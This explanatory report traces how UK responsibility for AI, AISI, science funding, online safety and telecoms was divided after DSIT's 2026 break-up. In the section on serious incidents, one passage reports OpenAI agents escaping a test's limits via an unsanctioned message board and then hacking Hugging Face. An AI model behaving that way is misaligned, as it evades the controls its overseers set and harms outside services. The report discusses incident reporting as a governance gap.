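Narayan was a parliamentary under-secretary, the lowest ministerial rank, at DSIT from September 2025 until the day Burnham took office. He then became Minister for Artificial Intelligence, jointly in the Cabinet Office and BIST, with the right to attend cabinet, according to Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*. He is now a minister of state, one rank above his old post and one below secretary of state. City AM gives his departments as OPMC and BIST, which is effectively the same because OPMC contains the core of the Cabinet Office.

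The prime minister can invite ministers to attend every cabinet meeting without making them full members. One reason to do this is that the law limits the number of cabinet-level salaries. These ministers normally see the papers, hear colleagues' plans and can argue with them. The cabinet rarely votes, because the prime minister sums up the discussion and states the decision, so there is little difference during a meeting between attending and being a full member.

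Narayan has no department of his own, so he has no permanent secretary and no separate budget to move between programmes. Acts of Parliament usually give powers to "the Secretary of State", and he is not one. Attending cabinet doesn't let him instruct another minister's officials, so he needs Reynolds to agree to anything he wants from BIST, and Lisa Nandy, the secretary of state at DCMS, to agree to anything he wants from GDS.

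Narayan now attends cabinet, which he did not do in his old job, and AI is his only brief. At DSIT, Liz Kendall represented AI in cabinet along with science, telecoms and online safety. Bill Mitchell, a BCS fellow whom Penketh quotes, called the change an overdue recognition of AI's importance across government, but also warned of possible disruption to AI governance.

### Where the AI Security Institute sits

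Sources differ on where AISI is moving. According to the fact sheet, responsibility for it moves to the Cabinet Office. Baroness Anderson had told peers the day before that it would be part of OPMC, and two days later the Cabinet Office also said it was moving to OPMC.

Both descriptions are probably right, because OPMC and the Cabinet Office overlap. The fact sheet mentions AISI under its heading for OPMC, and the Cabinet Office announced Leung's new post at AISI in September. The most precise answer is therefore that AISI is in OPMC, within the Cabinet Office, although the fact sheet does not explain OPMC's legal status. AISI's website still described it as a research organisation within DSIT at the foot of the page carrying *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), dated 30 November. This is almost certainly an oversight.

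The letter is the best evidence of what the move means in practice. AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote it to Burnham on Sunday 29 November, and the next day he read parts of it aloud to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the directors warned that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could build better AI with no human involvement. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

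A warning from AISI's directors reached the prime minister and then Parliament in about a day, which supports putting AISI at the centre of government. But AISI already had a route to Downing Street before July because Leung worked for both, so a prime minister who wanted to hear from it could have done so under the old arrangement.

The move gave AISI no power over AI companies, which chose whether to let it test their models. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic, a leading American developer, had withheld its latest model from AISI. When Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked about the report in the Commons, Burnham acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security". By late October PoliticsHome was asking, in the headline of *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026),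 whether AISI was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

In July, the Business and Trade Committee asked AISI for a meeting as part of an inquiry into AI and the workforce. AISI left the request unconfirmed until September, then offered a date in the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, wrote to de Zoete on 7 September to complain and sent a copy to Narayan (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). AISI was changing departments during the delay, which may explain it, though Byrne gives no cause in his letter.

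### Regulation without an AI bill

Britain has no general law on AI. Existing regulators apply their own rules to it, so the Information Commissioner's Office deals with AI that uses personal data and the medicines regulator with AI in medical devices. DSIT was responsible for the overall policy and would have been the obvious department to prepare an AI bill.

Burnham's break-up of DSIT cannot have delayed an AI bill, because none was planned. The King's Speech of 13 May, which listed the laws the government planned for the parliamentary session, did not include one (Jones, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, 2026). The closest of its 37 bills was the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would put into law regulatory "sandboxes" where companies can test AI products while some rules are temporarily relaxed (Osborne Clarke, *Regulatory Outlook*, 2026). When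 peers asked about AI legislation on 16 July, four days before the change of prime minister, the government pointed to that bill and the work of AISI (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The fact sheet does not assign AI regulation to anyone. The Cabinet Office is most likely responsible because it has the overall strategy, and MPs have treated Narayan as the minister in charge. Chi Onwurah, the chair of the science committee, wrote to him on 4 September to ask whether AI developers' voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering legal requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She wanted an answer by 18 September, but it is unconfirmed whether she got one.

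Four days after her letter, the government declined to support MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. It called a ban the wrong approach but was "exploring" narrower measures on national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). A month later, ministers were still struggling to agree how far any rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

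Byrne's committee, since renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee to match BIST, published a more definite view on 18 November. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in how Britain controls AI. AISI has no legal right of access to models, developers do not have to report serious incidents, and nobody has the power to stop a dangerous system. The committee also wanted independent checks on companies' safety claims, evidence of safety before release, controls on models that companies use only internally, and protection for whistleblowers. The committee's formal remit is BIST, but much of its case concerns AISI and AI strategy, which are in the Cabinet Office.

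Burnham took up several of these points on 30 November, but as aims for an international agreement. Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. It also says developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check their work, and AI should stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and to the AI companies.

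Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2 December 2026) reports that international agreement will come before any dedicated British law. There is a reasonable case for that order, since most of the leading developers are American and a company that dislikes a British rule can release its model elsewhere first. But the G20 works by consensus and includes the United States, China and Russia, so an agreement could take a long time or be very vague. Britain could also close some of the gaps the committee identified without a treaty. For example, it could now require developers to report incidents to AISI, much as it plans to make essential services report serious cyber attacks.

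Smaller AI governance projects also lost their department in July. In the week of the break-up, BCS was launching a government-backed consortium to make AI auditing a recognised profession. According to Penketh, BCS was still waiting to hear which department would be responsible for the project.

### Computing power, investment and copyright

AI is hard to separate from the rest of technology policy, partly because ministers use the term loosely. According to Computer Weekly, Anderson admitted to peers that ministers often say "AI" as shorthand for technology or science. Three of DSIT's responsibilities lie on the boundary between the two policy areas.

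The Sovereign AI Unit, which some reports call the Sovereign AI Fund, is the clearest of them, since Anderson said it would move to BIST. It backs British AI companies, which fits BIST's plan to link research with public investment funds. Lionel Tarassenko asked Anderson to assure him that the unit and AISI would not lose momentum during the move, and she pointed to Narayan's new job. That job probably makes most sense for the unit, because Narayan is a minister in both OPMC, where the Taskforce sets the strategy, and BIST, which has the money for companies.

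It is less clear who is responsible for computing capacity. DSIT was responsible for the AI Growth Zones and the expansion of public research computing, but neither the fact sheet nor the July announcement about the Taskforce mentions them. Narayan praised Leung in September for helping to establish the zones, which suggests that he still follows them but does not show which department runs them. BIST probably has much of the spending on research computers, because UKRI, which is now under BIST, helps to provide them. The overall plan for computing power could equally count as AI strategy and belong to the Taskforce.

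Who is responsible for AI may matter less for data centres than it seems. A new data centre needs a large electricity connection and planning permission, and DSIT controlled neither. It had to negotiate with the energy department, the housing ministry and local councils. Whoever has taken over the work will have to do the same, perhaps with a little more help from No. 10.

Copyright already involved two departments. The Intellectual Property Office, an agency of DSIT, was responsible for copyright law, while the culture department represented musicians, writers and film-makers. In December 2024 the two departments consulted on letting AI developers train models on copyrighted work unless its owner opted out, and the creative industries objected fiercely. Osborne Clarke noted that the King's Speech contained no plan to settle the matter. Narayan's appointment also appears to have left unclear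 who was in charge of copyright, judging by the headline of World IP Review's *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK's first Cabinet-level AI Minister* (2026).

The fact sheet does not mention the Intellectual Property Office. The Office belonged to the business department before DSIT existed and deals mostly with patents, trade marks and other business matters, so BIST is the department most likely to have taken it over. If that is right, a decision on AI and copyright now involves BIST for the law, DCMS for the creative industries and the Cabinet Office for AI strategy. Before July, it needed agreement between two secretaries of state, and the one at DSIT was responsible for both AI and the Intellectual Property Office. The creative industries might prefer this arrangement, because the department that represents them no longer has to negotiate with a single technology department.

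### The objection that Narayan's job is split

Dunlop objects that Narayan works across two departments and that neither has GDS, which includes i.AI. The counterargument is that AI affects every department and that only the centre of government can make all of them act.

The objection matters most in the public sector. Suppose the Taskforce wants every council to use Extract, the tool DSIT developed to process planning documents, within a year. Narayan can set that goal and argue for it in cabinet, but GDS's engineers work for DCMS, and the housing ministry is responsible for councils and planning policy. If Nandy wants the engineers to spend the year on something else, Narayan cannot overrule her and has to take the dispute to Haigh or Burnham. At DSIT, Kendall could have reassigned the engineers herself, though she too would have had to persuade the housing ministry and the councils.

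DSIT had the people who build AI tools but not enough authority over the departments that might use them. The Taskforce may have more authority, but it does not have those people. Dunlop doubts that the extra authority will achieve much, because GDS struggled to change how departments worked when it was in the Cabinet Office. That warning is fair but not conclusive, because the ministers who oversaw GDS there were also responsible for the rest of the Cabinet Office's work, whereas AI is Narayan's only subject.

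Burnham announced on 30 November that he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI. Cabinet committees are smaller groups of ministers whose decisions bind the whole government. This one could bring Narayan, Nandy and Reynolds together with Burnham, who alone can overrule all of them, and that makes it the best answer to Dunlop so far. Burnham added the committee four months after the break-up, which suggests that a joint minister and a Taskforce were not enough by themselves. The announcement does not list the committee's members or say how often it will meet.

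The reply about central authority is much more convincing on safety. AISI does not need i.AI to test models, and the major decisions about advanced AI involve national security and foreign policy, which the prime minister already handles. On 28 November, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and he planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. A secretary of state at DSIT would have found it harder to speak for the whole government in those calls. The Prime Minister's Office said the Budget also put another £500 million towards testing advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but it did not give AISI's share.

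That money and most of the autumn's announcements were about the dangers of AI. The Taskforce was set up to promote growth and improve public services, and its publicly known work between August and December consists mainly of appointments. Dunlop's objection may therefore not have been properly tested yet.

### What happens after a serious incident

In the last full week of November, attackers struck the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions. The Straits Times reported that Burnham told the Liaison Committee there was evidence AI had assisted the attackers. The Prime Minister's Office was more cautious, saying that investigations were continuing but that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools had enabled it.

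Burnham ordered an urgent investigation into the cause but did not publicly name the body that would carry it out. He also asked DWP for an expert-led review to find lessons for other departments, and asked Romeo to commission a rapid check of every department's cyber defences. Neither Narayan nor the Taskforce had an announced role in any of the three inquiries. AISI can help by finding out what kinds of attack current models can carry out, but it is a research and testing body and does not police computer networks.

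In Parliament, the work and pensions secretary answers for the department and its systems, and Narayan answers for AI policy in the Commons. Anderson can speak for the Cabinet Office in the Lords. This time Burnham answered many of the questions himself, because he was already due to appear before the Liaison Committee.

Changing the rules on cyber attacks is fairly straightforward because a bill is already going through Parliament. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make essential services such as hospitals and water companies report serious attacks within 24 hours, and would also cover data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. The bill does not yet cover the government's own services. Ministers plan an amendment that would commit them to reviewing whether it should, but this would not automatically make the Department for Work and Pensions follow the new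 rules.

An accident at an AI company would be harder to deal with. In July several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. They then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. In September Onwurah asked Narayan what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether he thought they were adequate. In November Byrne's committee listed mandatory incident reporting among the ten gaps.

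If something similar happened in Britain now, AISI would be the obvious body to investigate, but it would need the company's cooperation to examine the model. The police could look into any crime, and the Information Commissioner's Office could act if personal data had leaked. Narayan would have to explain the government's response to MPs. He could propose a law requiring developers to report such incidents and give AISI access to their models, but he would need the agreement of the cabinet and then Parliament. Burnham could speed that up more than anyone, but he has chosen to seek agreement in the G20 first.

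## Who is now responsible for science, research and new technologies

Nearly all responsibility for science went to BIST, so it is easier to trace than responsibility for AI. Jonathan Reynolds leads the department, and Chris McDonald is the science minister. They oversee UKRI and most of DSIT's former budget. It has not been confirmed which minister is responsible for a few subjects, including semiconductors and Britain's part in the EU's Horizon Europe programme.

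### What BIST took on

The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, gives BIST the job of supporting "new and emerging sectors" from basic research to large companies. UKRI, which consists of seven research councils, Research England and Innovate UK, does most of the early part of that work. The old business department already oversaw the British Business Bank, which invests in growing firms, so one department now covers both stages.

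The two stages were already connected before July. For example, Innovate UK repeatedly funded Cambridge GaN Devices, a university spinout that makes energy-efficient semiconductors, and in 2025 an arm of the British Business Bank invested £5 million in it. The government describes this case in its *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* (2026), an update it published six weeks before the break-up. By then, ministers had begun changing Innovate UK to link more companies with the bank and the National Wealth Fund. The merger may speed this up.

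BIST also gained the Investment Security Unit, which was never part of DSIT. The unit came from the Cabinet Office and administers the National Security and Investment Act, as BCS explains. The Act lets ministers examine takeovers and investments that might harm national security, and block them if necessary. The business department did this work until 2023, and briefly had a *Minister of State (Minister for Science and Investment Security)*.

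Putting the unit beside officials who know the technologies involved makes some sense, but BIST also has to attract foreign investors, and it oversees a bank that owns shares in some of the companies they might want to buy. In May 2026 the British Business Bank invested £40 million in Quantum Motion, a British quantum computing firm. If a foreign company made an offer for Quantum Motion, BIST would have to decide whether the sale was safe while overseeing one of the sellers. The Act gives the powers to the secretary of state, so Reynolds probably takes these decisions now, but this is unconfirmed.

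### Chris McDonald's brief

Patrick Vallance resigned as science minister on 20 July for personal reasons. The government's page *Minister of State (Minister for Science, Innovation and Investment)* dates Chris McDonald's appointment at BIST to the following day. Times Higher Education reported on 4 August that BIST had repeatedly declined to confirm the appointment, even after a Labour Party account named him on LinkedIn. Confirmation came a week later, according to Times Higher Education's *Chris McDonald 'will challenge researchers more than Vallance'* (2026), so researchers went three weeks without official confirmation of who their minister was.

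McDonald studied chemical engineering, managed a research laboratory at Tata Steel and then ran the Materials Processing Institute, a research centre in north-east England. Vallance had been a medical academic and head of research at the drug company GSK. John Womersley, a former head of one of the research councils, told Times Higher Education that scientists saw Vallance as a friend, while McDonald would be "the sort of minister who needs to be convinced". Womersley thought this could make McDonald the better advocate, because arguments that have convinced a sceptical minister are more likely to persuade the Treasury.

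McDonald is responsible for research, life sciences, quantum technology, engineering biology, technology investment and finance for growing companies. He is also a minister in the health department, where he shares responsibility for the Office for Life Sciences. This is a lot for one person, but Vallance also had many responsibilities, which by the end included nuclear energy and the plan for economic growth between Oxford and Cambridge, according to Times Higher Education's *Patrick Vallance and Liz Kendall leave DSIT roles in reshuffle* (2026).

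The larger change is to the secretary of state's responsibilities. *Minister of State (Minister for the Future of Work)* lists those of McDonald's colleague Kate Dearden as employment rights, industrial relations, competition, product safety, retail and the Post Office. Reynolds answers for all of these in cabinet, as well as for trade and steel. DSIT's secretary of state also had to divide her attention, since she covered telecoms and online safety as well as science. Reynolds's brief is wider, but the difference is probably smaller than critics of the merger suggest.

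### Bodies and technologies missing from the fact sheet

McDonald's official brief covers most of what the fact sheet leaves out, including the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, the Met Office and the National Physical Laboratory, which maintains the country's measurement standards. The brief also includes the Intellectual Property Office, confirming that copyright law went to BIST.

A different minister, Baroness Lloyd, is responsible for space. She covered the digital economy at DSIT and is now Minister for Space, Cyber and Regulatory Reform in both BIST and DCMS, according to her official biography, *Baroness Lloyd of Effra CBE*. The UK Space Agency, which had been inside DSIT's core department for less than four months, describes itself as part of BIST.

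| Work | Home before July 2026 | Home in December 2026 | Minister | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKRI, including Innovate UK | DSIT | BIST | Chris McDonald | Minister's answer in the Lords, as reported by Computer Weekly; McDonald's official brief |
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency | DSIT | BIST | McDonald | Government statement: McDonald's official brief |
| Met Office | DSIT | BIST | McDonald | Government statement: McDonald's official brief |
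| National Physical Laboratory | DSIT | BIST | McDonald | Government statement: McDonald's official brief |
| Intellectual Property Office | DSIT | BIST | McDonald | Government statement: McDonald's official brief |
| Quantum and engineering biology | DSIT | BIST | McDonald | Government statement: McDonald's official brief |
| UK Space Agency | DSIT | BIST | Baroness Lloyd | Government statements: UK Space Agency and Lloyd's biography |
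| Investment Security Unit | Cabinet Office | BIST | Probably Jonathan Reynolds | Government statement for the home; inference for the minister |
| Horizon Europe | DSIT | Probably BIST | Probably McDonald | Inference |
| Semiconductors | DSIT | Probably BIST | Unconfirmed | Inference |

Horizon Europe and semiconductors were in Vallance's brief when he was Minister of State for Science, Research and Innovation, but neither is in McDonald's. The trade association techUK expected McDonald to help shape Britain's association with the EU's next research programme (*Chris McDonald named Science Minister at newly formed DBIST*, 2026). That is a reasonable guess, since he oversees the rest of the research system. Horizon Europe ends in 2027, so someone will have to take on the question of association soon.

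Responsibility for semiconductors had already moved between ministers at DSIT. Kanishka Narayan used to oversee them, according to The Quantum Insider's *UK Government Puts AI at Cabinet Level as DSIT Is Dissolved*, which relays a BBC report. He may still do so, because he is a minister in BIST as well as the Cabinet Office. BIST's responsibility for emerging sectors also suggests that it took over semiconductors.

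DSIT looked after all six "frontier technologies" in the June update to the sector plan: AI, quantum, engineering biology, semiconductors, cyber security and advanced telecoms. AI strategy is now in the Cabinet Office, telecoms policy is in DCMS, and quantum and engineering biology are in BIST. UKRI is due to spend nearly £4 billion on the six by 2029-30, including over £1.5 billion on AI and over £1 billion on quantum. Much of the money for AI research therefore comes through a body that BIST oversees, although the Cabinet Office sets AI strategy.

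The Quantum Insider warns that dividing these subjects among several departments could make quantum policy harder to coordinate, but suggests that quantum companies could benefit from more spending on AI because they need some of the same supercomputers and specialised chips. Existing programmes continue unless ministers change them. The government had promised up to £2 billion for quantum technology, including up to £1 billion to buy large quantum computers in the early 2030s, and the first phase of the buying programme had started before the break-up.

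UKspace (2026), the space industry's trade body, was more positive. It called BIST a "significant strategic opportunity" because it had argued for years that government should treat space as an industry as well as a science programme.

### The research budget

The figures quoted for research funding differ mainly in what they cover. The £86 billion covers public R&D in all departments from April 2026 to March 2030. It includes DSIT's £58.5 billion, which in turn includes UKRI's £38.6 billion. The £9.22 billion that Baroness Anderson gave the Lords in July is almost certainly UKRI's budget for 2026-27, the first of the four years. Times Higher Education's *UKRI's annual budget to hit nearly £10 billion by end of decade* (2025) put that budget at £9.2 billion, a rise of 4.6%. Adding 4.6% to the £8.811 billion that DSIT had planned for 2025-26 gives £9.22 billion.

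UKRI's four-year total averages £9.65 billion a year, as the annual budget rises to nearly £10 billion by 2029-30. DSIT's accounts also show £9.65 billion for UKRI in 2025-26, which makes the R&D allocation of £9.22 billion look like a cut. But the accounts probably include money that the allocation leaves out, so the two figures can't be fairly compared.

Some of the 4.6% rise may also be a change in what the government counts. The Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE) pointed out that UKRI's budget from 2026-27 includes programmes it manages for DSIT, while the 2025-26 figure does not. CaSE also expected the budget to be broadly flat after inflation in the later years. Wellcome, a charity that funds health research, was unimpressed by the £86 billion headline figure and noted that research spending within the aid budget would halve to £400 million by 2029-30.

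These commitments appear unchanged since July, and in October UKRI still described itself as "backed by record government investment". It is unconfirmed whether the autumn Budget changed the research total. BIST will not get all of DSIT's £58.5 billion, because £240 million of it was for AISI, which is now in the Cabinet Office.

McDonald may change who decides how to spend some research funding. In November he hinted at devolving more of it and said the government wanted to invest in local strengths "wherever they happen to be", according to Times Higher Education's *Science minister hints at further devolution of R&D funding* (2026). Further devolution would fit Burnham's wider plans for the regions and could give mayors more say over money that UKRI now distributes.

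### How researchers' views changed

Universities were alarmed at first. Adam Tickell, the vice-chancellor of Birmingham, said the sector did not want to be "a small cog" in a large business department. Within days he was "enthusiastic about the future", according to Times Higher Education's *Editor's note* (2026). The magazine attributed the change partly to universities accommodating their new funders, and to Reynolds inviting their leaders to his first external engagement. Universities' public praise is weak evidence of what they think, because they need the department's money. But the magazine also found a serious argument for the merger, that a larger business department would have more influence in cabinet.

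The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, neither opposed the merger nor welcomed it outright. In its statement *Changes to government science department*, Paul Nurse asked that science not be a junior partner and urged Burnham and Reynolds to support the whole research system, which he said benefits health, security and education as well as growth. Wellcome's policy director, Beth Thompson, took a similar view in August. She saw benefits in the merger but said science could not serve only the needs of business.

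In a speech to university leaders in September, McDonald promised to build on Vallance's work and stressed keeping the benefits of British research in Britain, according to Salmon's *Chris McDonald sets out the government's innovation priorities* (2026). But he also suggested that he would make the case for science while the culture department did so for the arts. This caused a row, since UKRI also funds research in the arts and humanities. About a week later, Hetan Shah of the British Academy, which represents those subjects, said McDonald had assured the academy of his strong support for all disciplines, according to Research Agenda's *Science minister "keenly aware" of pressure on university finances* (2026).

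McDonald has endorsed longer and larger grants to reduce paperwork, and UKRI has continued the funding reforms that Vallance inspired. Ben Johnson, the former ministerial adviser, predicted in July that Burnham might scale back or scrap many of Vallance's policies, but there is little sign of that so far.

Graeme Reid, a professor of research policy at University College London, was reassured by history, telling Times Higher Education that budgets had been protected when science was last in a business department. In 2010, for example, the government froze the science budget in cash terms while it cut most of the business department's other spending. Inflation still reduced the value of the frozen budget, so science did well only compared with the department's other areas. Chemistry World was less confident, because other industries bring the Treasury money more directly and have powerful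 lobbies.

Earlier science ministers in business departments had other responsibilities too. The minister for science and investment security also covered critical minerals, shipbuilding, space, AI and nuclear fusion. McDonald's list is shorter, and science now brings far more money to the department than business does. These are good reasons to doubt that BIST will neglect science, though they don't mean any particular project is safe.

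### Who answers for Jodrell Bank

Jodrell Bank, the University of Manchester's observatory in Cheshire, was the first test of the new arrangement. On 27 July, news broke that UKRI's Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC) had decided to stop funding e-MERLIN, a network of seven radio telescopes run from the site, when its current grant of £2.8 million a year ends in March 2028. Many people mistakenly took this to mean that the government was closing the observatory. The observatory's leaders said the site could close without other money, according to Times Higher Education's *Jodrell Bank loses funding as STFC details physics cuts* (2026). The university stressed the same day that it "remains open" (University of Manchester's *Our response to the UKRI/STFC e-MERLIN funding announcement* (2026)).

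STFC's cuts began well before the department was broken up. Its core budget is flat from 2026 to 2030, while its energy, staff and foreign currency costs are rising. It has to save £162 million a year by 2029-30, about 15% of its spending. Wonkhe's *Jodrell Bank Observatory could cease all observations as STFC funding cuts announced* describes this saving as unlike that of any other research council. According to UKRI's *STFC details outcomes for future physics projects*, STFC reviewed its projects with its expert advisers, UKRI's executive committee recommended a plan, and UKRI's board agreed it on 1 July. This was 19 days before Burnham became prime minister.

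The physicist Brian Cox blamed hasty decisions by UKRI, "overseen by a government department that no longer exists". This is partly fair, because DSIT had divided up the research budget and was responsible for UKRI. That responsibility passed to BIST when DSIT was abolished. UKRI's chief executive, Ian Chapman, and STFC's executive chair, Michele Dougherty, answer for UKRI's decision to drop e-MERLIN. McDonald answers for UKRI and its overall funding, and Reynolds answers for McDonald's department in cabinet.

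This was hard to see at the time. When UKRI announced the cut, BIST was still refusing to say who the science minister was, and Chi Onwurah cited Jodrell Bank in her August letter as a case where "accountability is needed". When Parliament returned in September, several members of the government other than McDonald had to speak about the cuts. Dearden, the minister for the future of work, told MPs that the affected facilities were "national assets". Burnham told them on 1 September that there must be a way to save Jodrell Bank and that "we will find it", according to Times Higher Education's *Burnham vows to save Jodrell Bank research following outcry* (2026).

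Nine days later, according to Hansard, Baroness Ramsey, a government whip, told the Lords that e-MERLIN's funding would not continue beyond the current agreement. She added that Britain was spending £327 million by 2030 on the Square Kilometre Array, an international radio telescope project with its headquarters at Jodrell Bank. Her answer and Burnham's promise are compatible only if the money comes from elsewhere or he saves the site without saving e-MERLIN.

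An astronomer who blogs as telescoper (2026) feared in *A Reprieve for Jodrell Bank?* that the observatory might survive as "more of a heritage site". Burnham had called it both a heritage asset and a research asset, and DCMS is responsible for heritage. The blogger also warned that if STFC had to find the £2.8 million from its existing budget, it would cut something equally good that had fewer famous supporters. Political intervention had saved the same network during an earlier STFC crisis in 2009.

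The sum is only about 0.03% of UKRI's budget for the year, so the government could easily afford it. The difficulty is the Haldane principle, under which scientists rather than ministers choose the projects. Burnham could respect the principle by giving STFC more money overall, but STFC might then spend it on something else. If he gives money specifically to e-MERLIN, other physicists will reasonably ask why he doesn't rescue their projects too. Those physicists include researchers at the Boulby underground laboratory, which faces a 40% cut to its operating budget.

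By October the university was looking for other sources of income, according to Times Higher Education's *Manchester seeks alternative Jodrell funds despite Burnham pledge* (2026). Times Higher Education's *Burnham ally urges chancellor to reverse physics cuts* (2026) reported that Cox and Steve Rotheram, the Liverpool city region mayor and an ally of Burnham, were among those who raised the cuts before the Budget. e-MERLIN has about 15 months of funding left, and it is unconfirmed whether the government has found the money for it.

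## Who is now responsible for online safety, telecoms and data protection

The culture department (DCMS), led by Lisa Nandy since July 2024, took over most of DSIT's work on rules for technology companies, but most of DSIT's money went to BIST. DCMS now makes policy on online safety, misinformation, telecoms and broadband, alongside its existing media and youth policy. It also took in GDS. DCMS oversees the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) as well, although the government took several weeks to confirm this.

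### The Act, the minister and the regulator

*Machinery of Government changes* justifies this grouping on the grounds that traditional boundaries between print, broadcasting and social media "have dissolved". They have dissolved for audiences, but they remain in law. The Online Safety Act covers search engines and services where users share content with each other. Providers must assess the risk of illegal content and of harm to children, and run proportionate systems to reduce it. Ofcom mostly judges those systems rather than individual posts. A broadcaster needs a licence from Ofcom, which can fine it over a single programme. No state regulator oversees newspapers, and the Act exempts articles on their own websites. The same false story would therefore fall under different rules on Facebook, on television and in a newspaper, and putting the officials in one department does not change those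 rules.

Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, also stressed the differences when he told MPs on 20 October that online safety had turned a regulator of telecoms competition and broadcasting standards into a "very different animal" (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *The work of Ofcom*, 2026). About 450 of Ofcom's staff have joined because of the new work. The government's argument applies better to future laws, because one department can now consider how a new rule for social media would affect broadcasters and newspapers.

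The Online Safety Act did not change in July. Parliament imposed its duties on companies in 2023, and a new department cannot remove them. *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026), projects full implementation by mid-2027.

The powers that the Online Safety Act gives to "the Secretary of State" moved to Nandy. The Act does not name a department, so she could use them without an amendment. She can set priorities that Ofcom must take into account, and add to the list of crimes that platforms must do most to prevent. She can also tell Ofcom to change a draft code of practice, but only for limited reasons such as national security.

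These codes set out how companies can meet their duties. Ofcom writes them, but a minister has to lay them before Parliament. Murray laid changes to four codes and one new code for DCMS on 16 November (Murray, 2026, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*). Among other things, Ofcom recommends that services look for previously unidentified child sexual abuse images and ban users who share such images. If neither House objects within 40 days, Ofcom can issue the codes, and they take effect 21 days later, in mid-January 2027 at the earliest. A DSIT minister would have followed the same steps.

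Ofcom also kept its independence. It decides which companies to investigate and how much to fine them, and Nandy cannot order it to open or drop a case. Ofcom has to go to court to block a website or cut off its income. Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom to a Lords committee, explained that Ofcom can do so only while a site is breaking the rules. A site that blocks British users therefore escapes an order, even if it could easily return. Griffiths suggested letting Ofcom apply for orders in advance, or when a company refuses to pay a fine. Both changes would need legislation, which DCMS would now have to prepare.

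*Burnham's Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience*, a commentary from the defence and security think tank RUSI, makes a better case for the move than the government does. DSIT wanted investment from large technology companies but also had to confront them about harm on their services. According to RUSI, investment often took priority. DCMS has less reason to hold back, because attracting investment is mainly BIST's job. But DCMS's *About us* also lists strengthening the "digital and data economies" among its aims, so the department probably faces some of the same conflict.

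RUSI also links slow enforcement to confusion over which minister was responsible. That confusion can explain only part of the problem, since Ofcom enforces the rules. Cheshire told MPs that Ofcom had two lawyers in court that week against 50 from Meta, TikTok and X. A more determined secretary of state could help Ofcom get more money or powers, but Ofcom would still have to win its cases.

Ofcom found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the child safety duties began in July 2025, according to the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), a transcript of evidence to peers. DSIT, rather than DCMS, was responsible for online safety during that period.

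### Misinformation

DCMS took over DSIT's policy on disinformation and misinformation, under the heading of "information resilience". The government defines disinformation as false or manipulated information spread deliberately to deceive, and misinformation as false information spread by mistake.

The Online Safety Act provides few powers against false statements, because most of them are legal. Foreign interference is one of the offences that platforms must deal with, but RUSI notes that a foreign power's involvement is hard to prove. The Foreign Affairs Committee called this a loophole. In the summer of 2026, after someone posted footage of a stabbing in Belfast, false claims and calls to action spread on social media, and violence followed. Ofcom can act if a platform's systems fail to deal with illegal incitement, but it has much less power over false rumours.

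RUSI says seven departments dealt with information threats before DSIT closed, leaving six. The Home Office still handles domestic threats and the Foreign Office handles those from abroad. RUSI wants DCMS to lead on media literacy and platform rules, Parliament to widen the Act, and a new body to detect and respond to organised campaigns.

Ofcom's statutory advisers, the Online Information Advisory Committee (2026), are more cautious. In a report of 13 October, they described the subject as "deceptions and mistakes" and suggested that overreacting might be a greater threat than the falsehoods. They favour work on specific harms such as fraud and foreign interference. RUSI would agree about foreign interference, so the two mainly disagree over how much further the law should go. It is unconfirmed whether DCMS plans to widen the Act or support a new body.

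### Broadband and mobile networks

For the first two days, reports conflicted over whether telecoms would go to BIST or DCMS, until the fact sheet confirmed on 22 July that it would go to DCMS. According to ISPreview's *Government Responsibility for UK Broadband and Mobile Returns to DCMS* (2026), the move included the programmes of the former Building Digital UK, which the fact sheet does not name.

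Those programmes are Project Gigabit, which extends fast broadband, and the Shared Rural Network, which improves mobile coverage in the countryside. Building Digital UK kept both programmes when DSIT absorbed it, according to Murray (2025), then a DSIT minister. ISPreview saw no sign that Burnham would change the main targets. These are gigabit broadband for about 99% of premises by 2032 and the most advanced form of 5G in all populated areas by 2030.

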